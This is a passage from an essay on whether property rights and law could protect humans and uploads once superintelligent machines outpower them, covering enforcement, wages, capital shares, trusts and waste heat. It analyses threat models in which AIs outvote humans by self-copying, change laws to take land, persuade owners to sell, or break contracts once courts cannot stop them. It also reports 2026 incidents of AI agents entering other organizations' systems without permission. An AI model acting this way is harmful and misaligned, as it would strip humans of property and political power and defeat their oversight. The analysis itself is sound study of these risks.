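The parties could instead build an AI whose only job was to enforce the agreement. It would be the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack. If it had a 50% chance of catching a breach, it would have to impose a penalty of more than 150. It would also have to be stronger than any party or likely coalition, which would make it the dominant agency in Nozick's story. It would have to improve as the machines did, and whoever controlled those improvements could change what it enforced. If it improved itself, it would be another superintelligence whose promises the parties had to believe.

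A party can also leave a valuable deposit with another party and forfeit it by breaking its word. Nozick asks which agency will enforce the forfeit in such contracts. A machine strong enough to go to war might also be strong enough to take back its deposit. The arrangement works better if destroying the deposit is much easier than recovering it. A data centre that the machine needed and humans could reliably disable might serve. Software would be useless as a deposit if the machine kept a copy. The deposit should also be worth little to its holders, or they may be tempted to accuse the machine falsely so that they can keep it.

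Fearon adds that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new power or limiting its growth. Great powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. Machines could likewise leave humans in control of the electricity supply, or agree to add computers no faster than humans could accept. In the example, limiting the machines' chance of winning to 40% would be enough. But the machines would have to make this choice while humans could still threaten them, and someone would have to prevent them from reversing it later.

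### Losing property by lawful means

Henry VIII and the Indian parliament both changed the law before taking property. A machine that could get the law changed could likewise take humans' land without breaking the law.

Suppose a woman's meadow earns her 10 a year, and a machine would pay 1,000 for it. A tax of 2% a year on the value of all land would cost her 20, twice what the meadow earns. Unless she had other money, she would have to sell, even though every owner paid the same rate. Lawmakers could help her by taxing the meadow on what it earns as a meadow, but she would depend on their willingness to do so.

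Most governments can also force an owner to sell land for a public purpose, generally at about its market price. This power could override the ban on sales to machines in Tegmark's human-only zones. The ban might reduce the owner's compensation, because only humans could lawfully bid for the land. If they would pay only 50 for the meadow, its market price is 50, even if a machine could put it to more valuable use.

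Inflation is a different danger for pensioners. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Chalmers Reply #2* remarks that a little hyperinflation could wipe out all the old wealth. Ordinary inflation would work more slowly, but at 7% a year it halves the value of a fixed payment in about ten years. The landowners in Tegmark's mixed zones would need a basic income that rose with prices, and an honest party to measure those prices.

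The same reader imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The 10 billion humans would have one vote in every 10,001. The AIs would subsidize oxygen for beings already alive that needed it, but newcomers would have to pay for theirs.

AIs could create such a majority quickly. If one AI with a vote copied itself, and every copy then did the same, the AIs would outnumber 10 billion humans after 34 rounds. One more round would give them more than three-quarters of the votes, enough to meet most constitutional requirements for a large majority. Lawmakers could give each group of copies a single vote, but someone would then have to decide when copies had become different people. Votes in proportion to wealth would also favour the machines. Giving humans a veto would be safer, as long as the machines respected it.

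A government with no rules beyond property could not tax or compel a sale, so in this respect Tegmark's world is safer than a democracy full of copies. Courts would still have to decide what counts as property and what counts as damage to it, and they could change both without a vote. The human-only zones also make their own laws about land sales, and Tegmark suggests that machines could entice residents into campaigning to repeal the ban on them. He thinks even committed opponents of technology might want to sell some land to save a sick child.

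### Whether states protect people they do not need

Laws that favour ordinary people have usually depended on more than the constitution. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to take part. A government relies on people to pay taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, emigrate or refuse to serve. As AI takes over this work, a government loses less by ignoring them. People may still vote, but they will no longer be able to back up their votes by withholding something the government needs.

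This could happen without any machine rebelling. Each office or company replaces people because AI does the job better or more cheaply. Changes in one area reinforce changes in others, since economic power influences politics and culture, which then influence the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since they can often fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens.

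If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humans would be in a weaker position living on income from property than living on wages, even while they received more. A government that taxes wages depends on workers, who can stop working. Property owners would also have income to tax, but land keeps producing whoever owns it, so the government could take the land and would not need its owners.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) that the theory includes only feedback that pushes societies towards disaster. He says it leaves out people who notice what is happening and organize against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI may cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour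 of failure can ruin a sound bank.

Jedlička is right that resistance could change the course of events, but his historical comparisons are meant to illustrate what is possible and don't show how likely resistance is to succeed. A strike is useful only while somebody needs the strikers. Early signs of resistance are mixed. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this has not happened. Jedlička's comparison with a bank run also points to a danger, because owners who expected machines to stop honouring their titles might act while they were still strong, as the declining side does in Fearon's model.

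*Liberalism Forever* (2026) draws a more optimistic answer from history. It compares people who fear for humanity's long-term future with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society, such as pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital. He predicted a crisis and wanted to replace the whole system. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and power is more widely spread. The essay credits liberal institutions, including property, contract and democracy, with both promoting industrial growth and correcting its worst effects. But factories needed workers throughout this period, so the record doesn't show whether the institutions would have corrected themselves if workers had gained no leverage from withholding their labor.

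*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that a few people might gain extreme power, or that badly aligned AI might take it, but finds the argument much less convincing if neither happens. The essay's guess is that if AIs reliably do what people want, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either of those other disasters. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. A comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post about the paper, asks for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

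If every human had an aligned AI representative, it could manage her property, read every new bill and hire lawyers. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) accepts that this would help but thinks it would not be enough. States and corporations would have AIs too, and those might coordinate better than millions of assistants with different clients and aims. His best guess is that people would also need something like a state whose purpose was to keep its citizens powerful. Such a state would help owners a great deal, but the proposal assumes a way to keep a state loyal to people it doesn't need.

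### Obeying the law and caring about people

Some critics think relying on property rights is needlessly indirect. If developers had enough control over an AI to make it respect property, they could presumably also make it refrain from killing and help the poor, so they might as well make it care about humans directly.

Hanson argues in *Chalmers Reply #2* that relying on law requires less than guaranteeing an AI's values. He is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was an AI that would provably always have benign values and pass them on to every system it created. Hanson thinks that even attempting this would require very strict controls. He would rather have strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. People have long experience with such contracts.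 They can also check fairly easily whether a pension has arrived, but they cannot observe what an AI will value in a hundred years.

This is a good reason to begin with contracts, but it offers less reassurance once machines are stronger than the courts. A record of punctual payments only shows how an AI behaves while someone can make it pay. Once no one can, Hanson relies on machines fearing that a breach would unravel the contracts they use among themselves, but they may not have that fear about breaking contracts with humans.

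Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI agents to refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains. Human agents already have this duty, which stops an employer from profiting by sending someone else to commit a crime. An AI trained this way would leave the meadow alone whether or not it had anything to lose, so the proposal doesn't depend on giving machines property.

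Existing law may be a poor guide for such agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a human does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. The incidents suggest that developers cannot yet rely on training to make their most capable agents respect other people's boundaries. They don't show whether property would give an AI a reason to obey the law, because those agents owned nothing.

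Even a perfectly law-abiding AI would protect an owner only against people who broke the law. If a legislature full of copies transferred her meadow to someone else, the AI would have no legal reason to refuse to evict her. Developers could tell it to follow property law as it stood on a particular date and ignore later changes, but it would then ignore any reform that humans needed.

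## What humans and uploads would live on

Even if everyone respected their property rights, humans in Tegmark's world would still have to pay for food, shelter and energy, probably without earning wages. Uploads would have to pay for the computers they run on.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson explained in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that an upload's pay has to cover the cost of renting and running its hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get a second good upload to compete for that kind of job. Suppose hardware, energy and cooling cost $1,000 a year, and training a contract lawyer costs $1 million. If an investor trains one upload and makes 10,000 copies, each copy has to earn back only $100 of the training cost. Competition could then push a lawyer's pay down to a little over $1,100 in the first year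 and less after that, which a human lawyer could not live on.

Uploads would cause this fall in wages by agreeing to be copied. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more minds like hers. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the money for a new brain and body. She accepts if she thinks the copy would find life worth living while paying off the loan. As long as wages are high enough for that, she or another upload like her will accept the next offer. A few such uploads are enough to lower wages across a profession, since each can supply any number of workers. Lenders would look for capable minds that are content to work for very little, because those are the most likely to repay. Copies of these minds would soon make up most of the population.

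In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust copied minds. In the example, that is at most about $4,000 a year. Skilled uploads would earn little extra, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as the worst. In a passage of the book quoted by Econlib, Hanson gives two conditions: enough uploads must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organize to avoid competing with each other. Governments could set a minimum wage, but employers might run hidden copies, and Hanson expects places with such rules to lose business to places without them.

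Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. In Tegmark's world, uploads have to compete with superintelligences. The podcast host Jim Rutt told Hanson that designed AIs would soon outperform uploads because they wouldn't share human limits, such as a working memory that holds about seven items. Hanson replied that uploads would only need to be the best at a substantial fraction of tasks. If they were the best at none, the price of a designed AI would limit their pay. If such an AI could do the lawyer's work for $100 a year, an upload whose computer costs $1,000 a year would be $900 short. Running at a tenth of the speed would cut its costs to $100, but the upload would also do a tenth of the work and earn only $10.

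Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies a standard economic model to human wages. Output is

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. A worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is aY/L. An AI that can do any job counts as labour. Suppose a is 0.6 and AIs increase the supply of labour a thousandfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall only because the amount of land is fixed. With c at 0.05, they fall by 29%.

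Better technology can more than make up for either fall, and Epoch AI thinks wages could plausibly keep rising for many years. But technology will eventually approach physical limits, while the number of AIs could keep growing. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long because workers starved and became scarce. AIs need only energy, so human starvation would not make labor scarce enough to push wages back up. Epoch AI guesses a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Hanson's earlier growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also showed that wages could rise with computer productivity before machines replaced enough workers to bring them down. If so, people may have some years of high pay in which to buy property.

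### Uploads without savings

An upload with no savings would spend nearly all its pay on the computer that runs it, but it need not be miserable. Hanson points out that uploads never have to feel hunger or pain, and that luxurious virtual surroundings cost little compared with running the upload itself.

Free time would be expensive for uploads, however. An upload that works for 8 hours and rests for 16 needs three times as much computing per hour of work as a copy that works for 8 hours and then ends. Hanson therefore expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. If competition from them pushed pay down to the cost of running an upload only while it works, an upload that wanted time off would have to pay for it out of savings.

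Some copies would borrow, fail to earn enough, and lose their brains and bodies, which Hanson compares to eviction. An upload with a little money could instead retire by running very slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, the computer in the example would cost $1 a year, so $20 invested at 5% would pay for it indefinitely. But each year the retiree experienced would take a thousand calendar years, so even a short retirement would depend on interest payments and public order lasting for many centuries.

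Uploads could also outbid humans for energy. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall, running 260 times as fast as a human on very advanced hardware, would use about 16 watts, or 0.06 watts for each human-speed mind it could replace. At that rate, the roughly 100 watts a human body uses could support about 1,600 uploads living at human speed.

### Income from ownership

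Hanson expects humans to live like today's retirees, on stocks, bonds, land and patents. In his account, much of what uploads earn would go to the owners of their hardware and to their lenders. If most people owned a mix of assets that included shares in those lenders, they could stop working and still get richer. Humans' share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would rise quickly.

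Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why automation would increase the income from capital. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so when owners add more tools today, each tool earns less and workers earn more. Owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. Once machines can use the hammers, extra machines remain useful and the owners' share approaches 100%.

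People's incomes would then depend on what they already owned, and wealth is much more concentrated than wages. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public stocks, while the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have a house as their main asset, which doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy.

Mechanize's *Life after work* is more optimistic. Mechanize, where Assadi works, has a commercial interest in automation. The paper argues that most families own something, and that even small holdings would provide a good income in a much richer economy. Someone who needs $20,000 a year has to own $400,000 if investments return 5%, but only $100,000 if they return 20%. If she had only $5,000, a 20% return would give her $1,000 a year. If she reinvested the returns, she would have $100,000 in a little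 over 16 years, but she would need something else to live on until then. Higher returns would provide no income to people who have no investments.

Owners also have to replace equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, an owner whose chips are worth $100,000 and earn $40,000 a year has to reinvest $30,000 to replace the lost value, which leaves $10,000 to spend. If she spent all the earnings every year, her chips would be worth about $17,000 after five years.

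Writers disagree about whether the division of wealth would change. The blogger L Rudolf L argued that it would freeze. According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he reasoned that poor people could no longer get rich through founding, running or working in companies, because AIs would do all three, and that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, because some people will save more than others and the rich will have access to better investments. Astral Codex Ten suggests that taxes could reduce large fortunes, and that some owners might divide theirs among a great many children.

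A fixed distribution of wealth would suit humans in Tegmark's world, since they would keep the share they started with. But if patient savers end up with nearly everything, machines have an advantage because they can live indefinitely and may want very little besides more capital.

Living on capital while others work may also cause resentment. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that humans in Hanson's world would be greatly outnumbered, hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. He added that uploads would live through years in a day, so a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up to a large one within a human lifetime. At a thousand times human speed, 3,200 generations of 25 years would pass in 80 calendar years. If the risk were 0.1% per generation, the chance of at least one conflict in that time would be 96%. Hanson answers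 that people today rarely kill or rob retirees.

### Shares of a growing economy

Suppose humans and machines both earn 20% a year, compounded continuously. Machines reinvest everything, while humans spend 2 percentage points and so grow at 18%. If g is the gap between the two growth rates, the ratio of human to machine wealth after t years is its starting value multiplied by

e^(−gt).

With g at 0.02, the ratio of human to machine wealth falls to about 37% of its starting value in 50 years, as human wealth grows about 8,000-fold and machine wealth about 22,000-fold. The table shows what happens if humans own 90% of everything at the start.

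| Gap in yearly growth | Ratio after 50 years, compared with the start | Human share after 50 years | Human share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 37% | 77% | 55% |
| 5 points | 8% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 points | 0.7% | 6% | 0.04% |

With a small gap, humans remain the main owners for several generations. With a 10-point gap, they go from owning nearly everything to owning very little within one lifetime. If their wealth grows at 10% a year, though, it still increases almost 150-fold in the first 50 years.

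Humans could avoid most of the decline in the first row by not spending more as they got richer. If they started with 100 and spent 2 every year, instead of 2% of whatever they owned, the ratio would never fall below 90% of its starting value. Keeping spending fixed would be hard with a growing population or rising prices.

A 10-point gap would more likely come from lower returns than from higher spending. Trammell and Patel point out that companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. If machines start the fastest-growing companies and finance them from their own savings, humans may not be able to buy shares in them at any price.

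People who live on their capital may also invest too cautiously to keep up. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling her stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Under the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, she stakes 20% of her wealth each time, and this makes it grow fastest in the long run. Staking half would usually ruin her, even though the odds are in her favour. If she stakes only 5%, she will typically be almost 90,000 times poorer after 1,000 bets than if she had staked 20%. Trammell and Patel conclude that, among people who save at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who roughly follow this rule will eventually own nearly everything. A machine with few needs could follow it more easily than a family that has to pay for food after a bad year.

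### Land and energy prices

A human with 8,000 times her original wealth could still have trouble affording food if machines competed for the same land and energy. Epoch AI describes a future in which AIs bid up the price of land to run more computers, which makes food expensive to grow. This may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with few signs of an increase. But they expect that share to approach 100% if people or machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

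If land prices rise as fast as machine wealth, the ratio in the table also measures how much land humans can afford. With a 2-point gap, humans can buy thousands of times as many manufactured goods after 50 years if the prices of those goods stay the same, but only 37% as much land. A woman might start with enough money to buy ten times the land she needs to feed herself. After 115 years with a 2-point gap, or 23 years with a 10-point gap, she can no longer afford the land she needs.

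She wouldn't face this problem if she already owned the land and equipment that fed and powered her household. If the price of her field rose, she would be more tempted to sell it, but it would still grow as much food as before. Some land is also cheap today. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A human who wants to be sure of a living may be better off with some land of this kind than with a larger sum in shares.

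### Land in exchange for a perpetual income

Tegmark's landowners in the mixed zones gave up part of their land for a guaranteed permanent income. Suppose a field is worth $500,000 and the interest rate is 20%. A machine could offer $100,000 a year forever for it. If the owner rented the field out instead, she might get only $50,000 in the first year, with the rent rising by 10% a year. Both options have the same present value, since $100,000 ÷ 0.20 and $50,000 ÷ (0.20 − 0.10) both equal $500,000.

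The fixed income pays twice as much at first, but the rent overtakes it after about seven years. After 50 years the rent would be about $5.9 million a year, while the seller's descendants would still get $100,000. The seller could have matched the rent by reinvesting part of her income, but if she spent all of it, her family would lose most of the field's value even though she sold it at a fair price. Astral Codex Ten similarly recommends stocks over bonds because a fixed payment doesn't grow with the economy.

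Linking the payments to prices would help only if the contract used the prices of what she buys. Suppose she spends $30,000 of her income on food and housing and $70,000 on manufactured goods, and that over the next 20 years food and housing become five times as expensive while manufactured goods become 90% cheaper. She would then need $157,000 to buy the same things. But if machines do most of the buying, food and housing for humans might make up only 2% of all spending. An index based on the whole economy would then fall by about 80%, and her payments would fall to about $20,000, while her food and housing alone would cost $150,000. Payment in food and energy would avoid this. Taiwan's landlords had some protection of this kind because the government paid them partly in bonds redeemable in rice.

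The buyer might also default. With a 1% chance of default each year, the fixed income would be worth about $476,000 instead of $500,000, so investors would hardly notice the risk. But the family would have only a 37% chance of still receiving payments after a century. Defaults might also happen together, because the same small class of machines would owe money to every human seller. If the landowner had leased the field instead of selling it, she would at least have a right to take it back when the payments stopped, if someone would enforce that right.

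Population growth can also reduce each person's income or make it less secure. If the machine pays a fixed sum to each family, four children each receive a quarter of it, and sixteen grandchildren each receive a sixteenth. If it pays a fixed sum to each person, humans can increase what it owes without limit by having children or copying uploads, which gives it a growing reason to default. Tegmark's landowners are fairly safe mainly because most of them sold only a small part of their land and could live on the rest.

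### When capital changes form

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false. Trammell and Patel's picture of rich human heirs assumes that humans will own the machines. In a comment on their essay, one of Kulveit's colleagues instead expects AIs to end up owning nearly all capital. The comment cites Beren Millidge's argument that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs will know better than humans which ones to buy.

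In this argument, humans are like the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital of their time and had great political influence, yet much of the wealth from factories and railways went to people who understood the new industries and reinvested their profits. Humans who own today's houses and companies could fall behind in the same way if the valuable assets of the next economy haven't been invented yet.

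Even small losses to newcomers add up. If existing owners lose 1% of their share to new ones each time the economy doubles, they will have lost half of it after 69 doublings. That would take more than a thousand years if the economy doubles every 15 years, as Hanson told Rutt it does now, but less than six years if it doubles every month, as he expects in an economy of uploads.

Investors can reply that they don't need to know which assets will succeed if they own a little of everything. Hanson has recommended diversifying since 1994, and Astral Codex Ten prefers broad index funds to bets on AI companies, since IBM didn't get rich from the computing revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet revolution. Index funds don't include most private companies, but large public companies often own parts of them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. This would slow the decline in investors' share of wealth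 but not stop it, because a fund can't buy a share of a company whose owners don't need the fund's money.

Another answer, from Trammell and Patel, is that new fortunes go to newcomers today because entrepreneurs are people, who own themselves. If the entrepreneurs are AIs that belong to investors, the profits stay with the investors. This works for humans only as long as AIs can't own anything. In Tegmark's world they can, and Salib, Goldstein and Assadi all want to let them. Their proposals would give machines a reason to respect property, but would also let machines save and invest, so humans would have to accept a shrinking share in exchange for that protection.

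A shrinking share doesn't have to mean a lower standard of living. Some aristocratic families remained very rich because they owned land that the new economy needed. The Grosvenors, whose fields on the edge of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, are still among Britain's wealthiest families. But most landowners had no such land, and most humans might not own the sites that machines want most.

### Persuading owners to sell

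As Tegmark warned, machines could get much of the humans' land simply by persuading owners to sell. A machine could offer a landowner a large sum and make a new offer every week, adjusted to what it had learned about her. She would have to refuse every offer to keep the land.

Small differences in persuasiveness matter because humans are unlikely to get back land they sell to machines. If human buyers persuaded 1% of the remaining owners to sell each year, 61% of the original owners would still have their land after 50 years. If machines persuaded 3% a year, only 22% would. When one human sells land to another, humans still own it, but machines would have little reason to sell land back, and most humans could not afford it if they did.

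A machine might not have to deceive anyone. The owner who traded her field for $100,000 a year got a fair price and may have lived better than she would have on the rent. But her descendants lost out, since they had no say in the sale and could not earn the money to buy the field back. Trammell and Patel observe that some families have always wasted their fortunes, but that without wages neither the spender nor the heirs could ever recover.

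### Trusts and limits on sale

Owners can protect their descendants by limiting what each generation may do with the property. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to rely more on trusts that pay heirs an income but stop them from spending the capital quickly. An older device, the fee tail, kept land in a family by preventing the current holder from selling it outright or leaving it to anyone else. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago.

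Trammell and Patel also suggest that governments might need to limit the share of their wealth that people can spend each year, so that they can't use up the assets they and their heirs will always depend on. The right limit depends on prices and population. Suppose a family's investments return 20% a year, land prices rise by 17%, and the number of descendants grows by 1%. The family can spend 2% of its wealth a year and still leave each descendant able to buy as much land as before. If land prices rise by 19%, it can't spend anything. The limit would not help a family already too poor to live on 2%.

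Restrictions that stop heirs from selling also make it hard for them to invest in anything new. In 19th-century England, family settlements prevented many landowners from selling their estates and putting the money elsewhere. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let the current holder sell the land but required trustees to keep the proceeds for the heirs. A similar rule could let humans sell land and buy shares in a new industry without letting one generation spend the proceeds.

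The machines would then have to persuade the trustees. A human trustee could be as easy to win over as the owner, and an AI trustee might understand the offer but favour the buyer. Families could require several independent trustees to agree, or delay every sale by a year. A delay would help an owner who had given in to pressure, but it would not stop her from accepting an offer that still looked good a year later.

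Families could set aside enough land and equipment to supply their food and energy, with a strict ban on selling any of it, and put the rest of their property in a diversified fund that trustees could move into new industries. The land and equipment would protect them from rising prices and their own bad decisions, while the fund would give them a chance to keep up with the machines economically.

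None of this helps people who have no property to put in a trust. Hanson told io9 that such people might or might not get charity from other humans. He thought charity from uploads might be the chance to become uploads themselves, which would greatly reduce what they needed to live on.

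## What a rule of property alone leaves unprotected

A family with a well-run trust could still lose its harvest if a machine put a sunshade in orbit above its fields. The machine would not have touched the family's land, so under a rule that protects only property, the family would have grounds for complaint only if it owned the sunlight.

### Resources with no owner

Courts have disagreed about whether landowners have a right to sunlight. In English law, an owner whose window has had light for 20 years can usually stop a neighbour from blocking it. In 1959, a Florida appeals court let the Fontainebleau Hotel keep building a 14-storey extension that would shade the neighbouring hotel's pool on winter afternoons, because landowners had no right to light that reached them across someone else's land. Under the Florida rule, a superintelligence could shade the whole Earth without violating anyone's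 property rights.

Orbits and the deep seabed have no ordinary owners either. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, though since 2015 the United States has let its citizens own what they mine there. Under the UN's law of the sea, the minerals of the deep seabed are the common heritage of mankind, and an international authority licenses their mining. A government that only protected property would still need a rule for how unowned things become owned.

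The philosopher John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people own their labour, so someone who works on an unowned thing makes it their own. It is unclear how far such a claim extends. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Locke also required the taker to leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition now called the Lockean proviso. Someone who drinks from a river easily meets this condition, because the next person still has a whole river.

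Locke's proviso, that anyone who claims an unowned resource must leave enough and as good for others, causes trouble when the supply runs out. Suppose there are 100 good orbits for solar collectors and 101 machines that need one. Whoever takes the last orbit leaves nothing for the remaining machine, so nobody may take it. But then whoever takes the 99th leaves only an orbit that nobody may take, which also breaks the proviso. The same reasoning applies to each earlier orbit, back to the first, so on a strict reading nobody could own any of them.

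Nozick noticed this problem and weakened the proviso. In his version, a taker must not leave others worse off than they would be if the thing had stayed open for everyone to use. Losing the chance to claim it for yourself doesn't count as being worse off, and the taker can meet the condition by compensating anyone who is. For example, the rule still forbids the owner of the only waterhole in a desert from charging whatever he likes.

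Even this weaker proviso would protect the sunlight that farmers already use. A machine could block that sunlight only if it compensated them, perhaps by delivering as much food as the fields would have grown. The farmers would then eat as well as before but depend on the machine for every meal. But nearly all sunlight misses the Earth, and humans have never used it, so under the proviso machines could take it all and owe them almost nothing. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that energy use growing by 10% a year would equal the Sun's entire output in about 300 years.

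The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares ownership only with a world in which nobody owns anything. Suppose two people gather food on common land until one fences it and hires the other, paying him slightly more than he used to gather. The hired man is no worse off, so Nozick's proviso is satisfied. But he might have done far better if he had fenced the land himself or the two had divided it. Humans would be in his position if machines claimed the solar system and paid them a little for it.

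Libertarians can answer that the trouble comes from too little ownership, and that humans should divide up these resources before machines are able to use them. Some libertarians hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. If 8 billion people each received an equal share of the Sun's output, every share would be more than 2,000 times the energy that all of humanity uses today, and every human would own something they could rent out. But this division would be a political decision about who should have what, made before there was any ownership of these resources for a rule of property to protect. Humans would also have to make it while they still had the power to.

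### Harm that crosses a boundary

Suppose a machine's computing centre releases warm water that does 30 worth of damage a year to a woman's fish pond, and that a cooling tower would prevent this for 20. The tower will be built whichever of them holds the right. If she has a right to cool water, the machine will build it, because that costs less than paying for the damage. If the machine has a right to release the water, she will pay for the tower to avoid the larger loss.

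The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will settle on the least wasteful arrangement, whoever holds the right at first. This is the best libertarian reply to the problem of pollution, because it requires courts to decide who owns what but no regulator.

Who holds the right still determines who pays, which matters a great deal if one side is poor. A woman with only 5 to spend can't buy the tower, so the water stays warm. If she had owned the right to cool water, she would have got the tower. Holding the right also makes her neighbour's wealth less of a threat, because she can refuse any offer, but only if courts will order the machine to stop. In 1970 New York's highest court ruled on a cement plant whose dust and vibrations harmed people living nearby. Closing the plant would have cost far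 more than they were losing, so the court let it keep running once it had paid them $185,000 for all past and future damage. A machine in the same position could in effect buy the right to warm the pond at a price set by a judge.

Bargaining also breaks down when many owners have to agree. If 10,000 people can each forbid the warm water, and each is 99.9% likely to accept the machine's offer, the chance that all of them accept is about 1 in 22,000. Some will hold out for a better price. If the machine holds the right instead, the 10,000 have to raise money for the tower, and each would rather leave it to the others. Coase thought that regulation might do better than bargaining when smoke affected large numbers of people.

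### Waste heat

Heat from machines could affect every owner on Earth. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a clean source such as nuclear fusion. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, which is a steady 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so 1% of that is 60 times present demand. With growth of 10% a year, the number of years t before demand reaches that level satisfies

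2 × 10¹³ × 1.1ᵗ = 1.2 × 10¹⁵,

which gives t = ln 60 / ln 1.1, or about 43 years.

A formula from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, gives the resulting warming. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so if waste heat equals a fraction q of the sunlight absorbed, the surface warms by

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is the starting temperature, about 288 kelvins. With q at 0.01, the warming is 0.7 °C. This leaves out feedbacks, such as the additional water vapour that warmer air holds. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat would come to 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam give for the greenhouse effect of human activity so far. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts, to warm the Earth by about 3 °C in the end. In proportion, 2.4 watts would add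 nearly 2 °C.

If waste heat kept growing at 10% a year, it would be ten times as great after another 24 years, and the formula gives 7 °C of warming before any feedbacks. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that about a century of such growth would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

Growth of 10% a year is very fast by past standards. Energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate it would take roughly 190 years to reach the 1% level. Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI's demand for electricity has grown by 15% a year over the last five years, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. In an economy where robots built more robots, however, 10% could be slow. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that the number of such robots might at first double in about a year. If energy use doubled as quickly, it would reach the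 1% level in six years.

Solar power on the ground can cause less warming, because the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Suppose panels that reflect 10% of the light cover ground that reflects 30%. For each watt the panels absorb, only 0.22 watts would otherwise have gone back into space. But if the panels turn a quarter of what they absorb into electricity, they add 0.89 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, which removes most of the advantage.

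Machines could also move their computers into orbit. Nachtrieb and Smith consider solar collection in space the obvious next step. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which might profit from this, but their arithmetic doesn't depend on his employer. Computers in orbit would no longer heat the Earth, but their owners would compete for orbits and sunlight that nobody owns.

A strict libertarian could treat any heat that reaches someone else's land as trespass, which would forbid almost every engine and stove. Rothbard avoided that result by requiring strict proof of who had harmed the victim and how. But a farmer whose wheat failed in a hot summer could never show which of a million computing centres was responsible.

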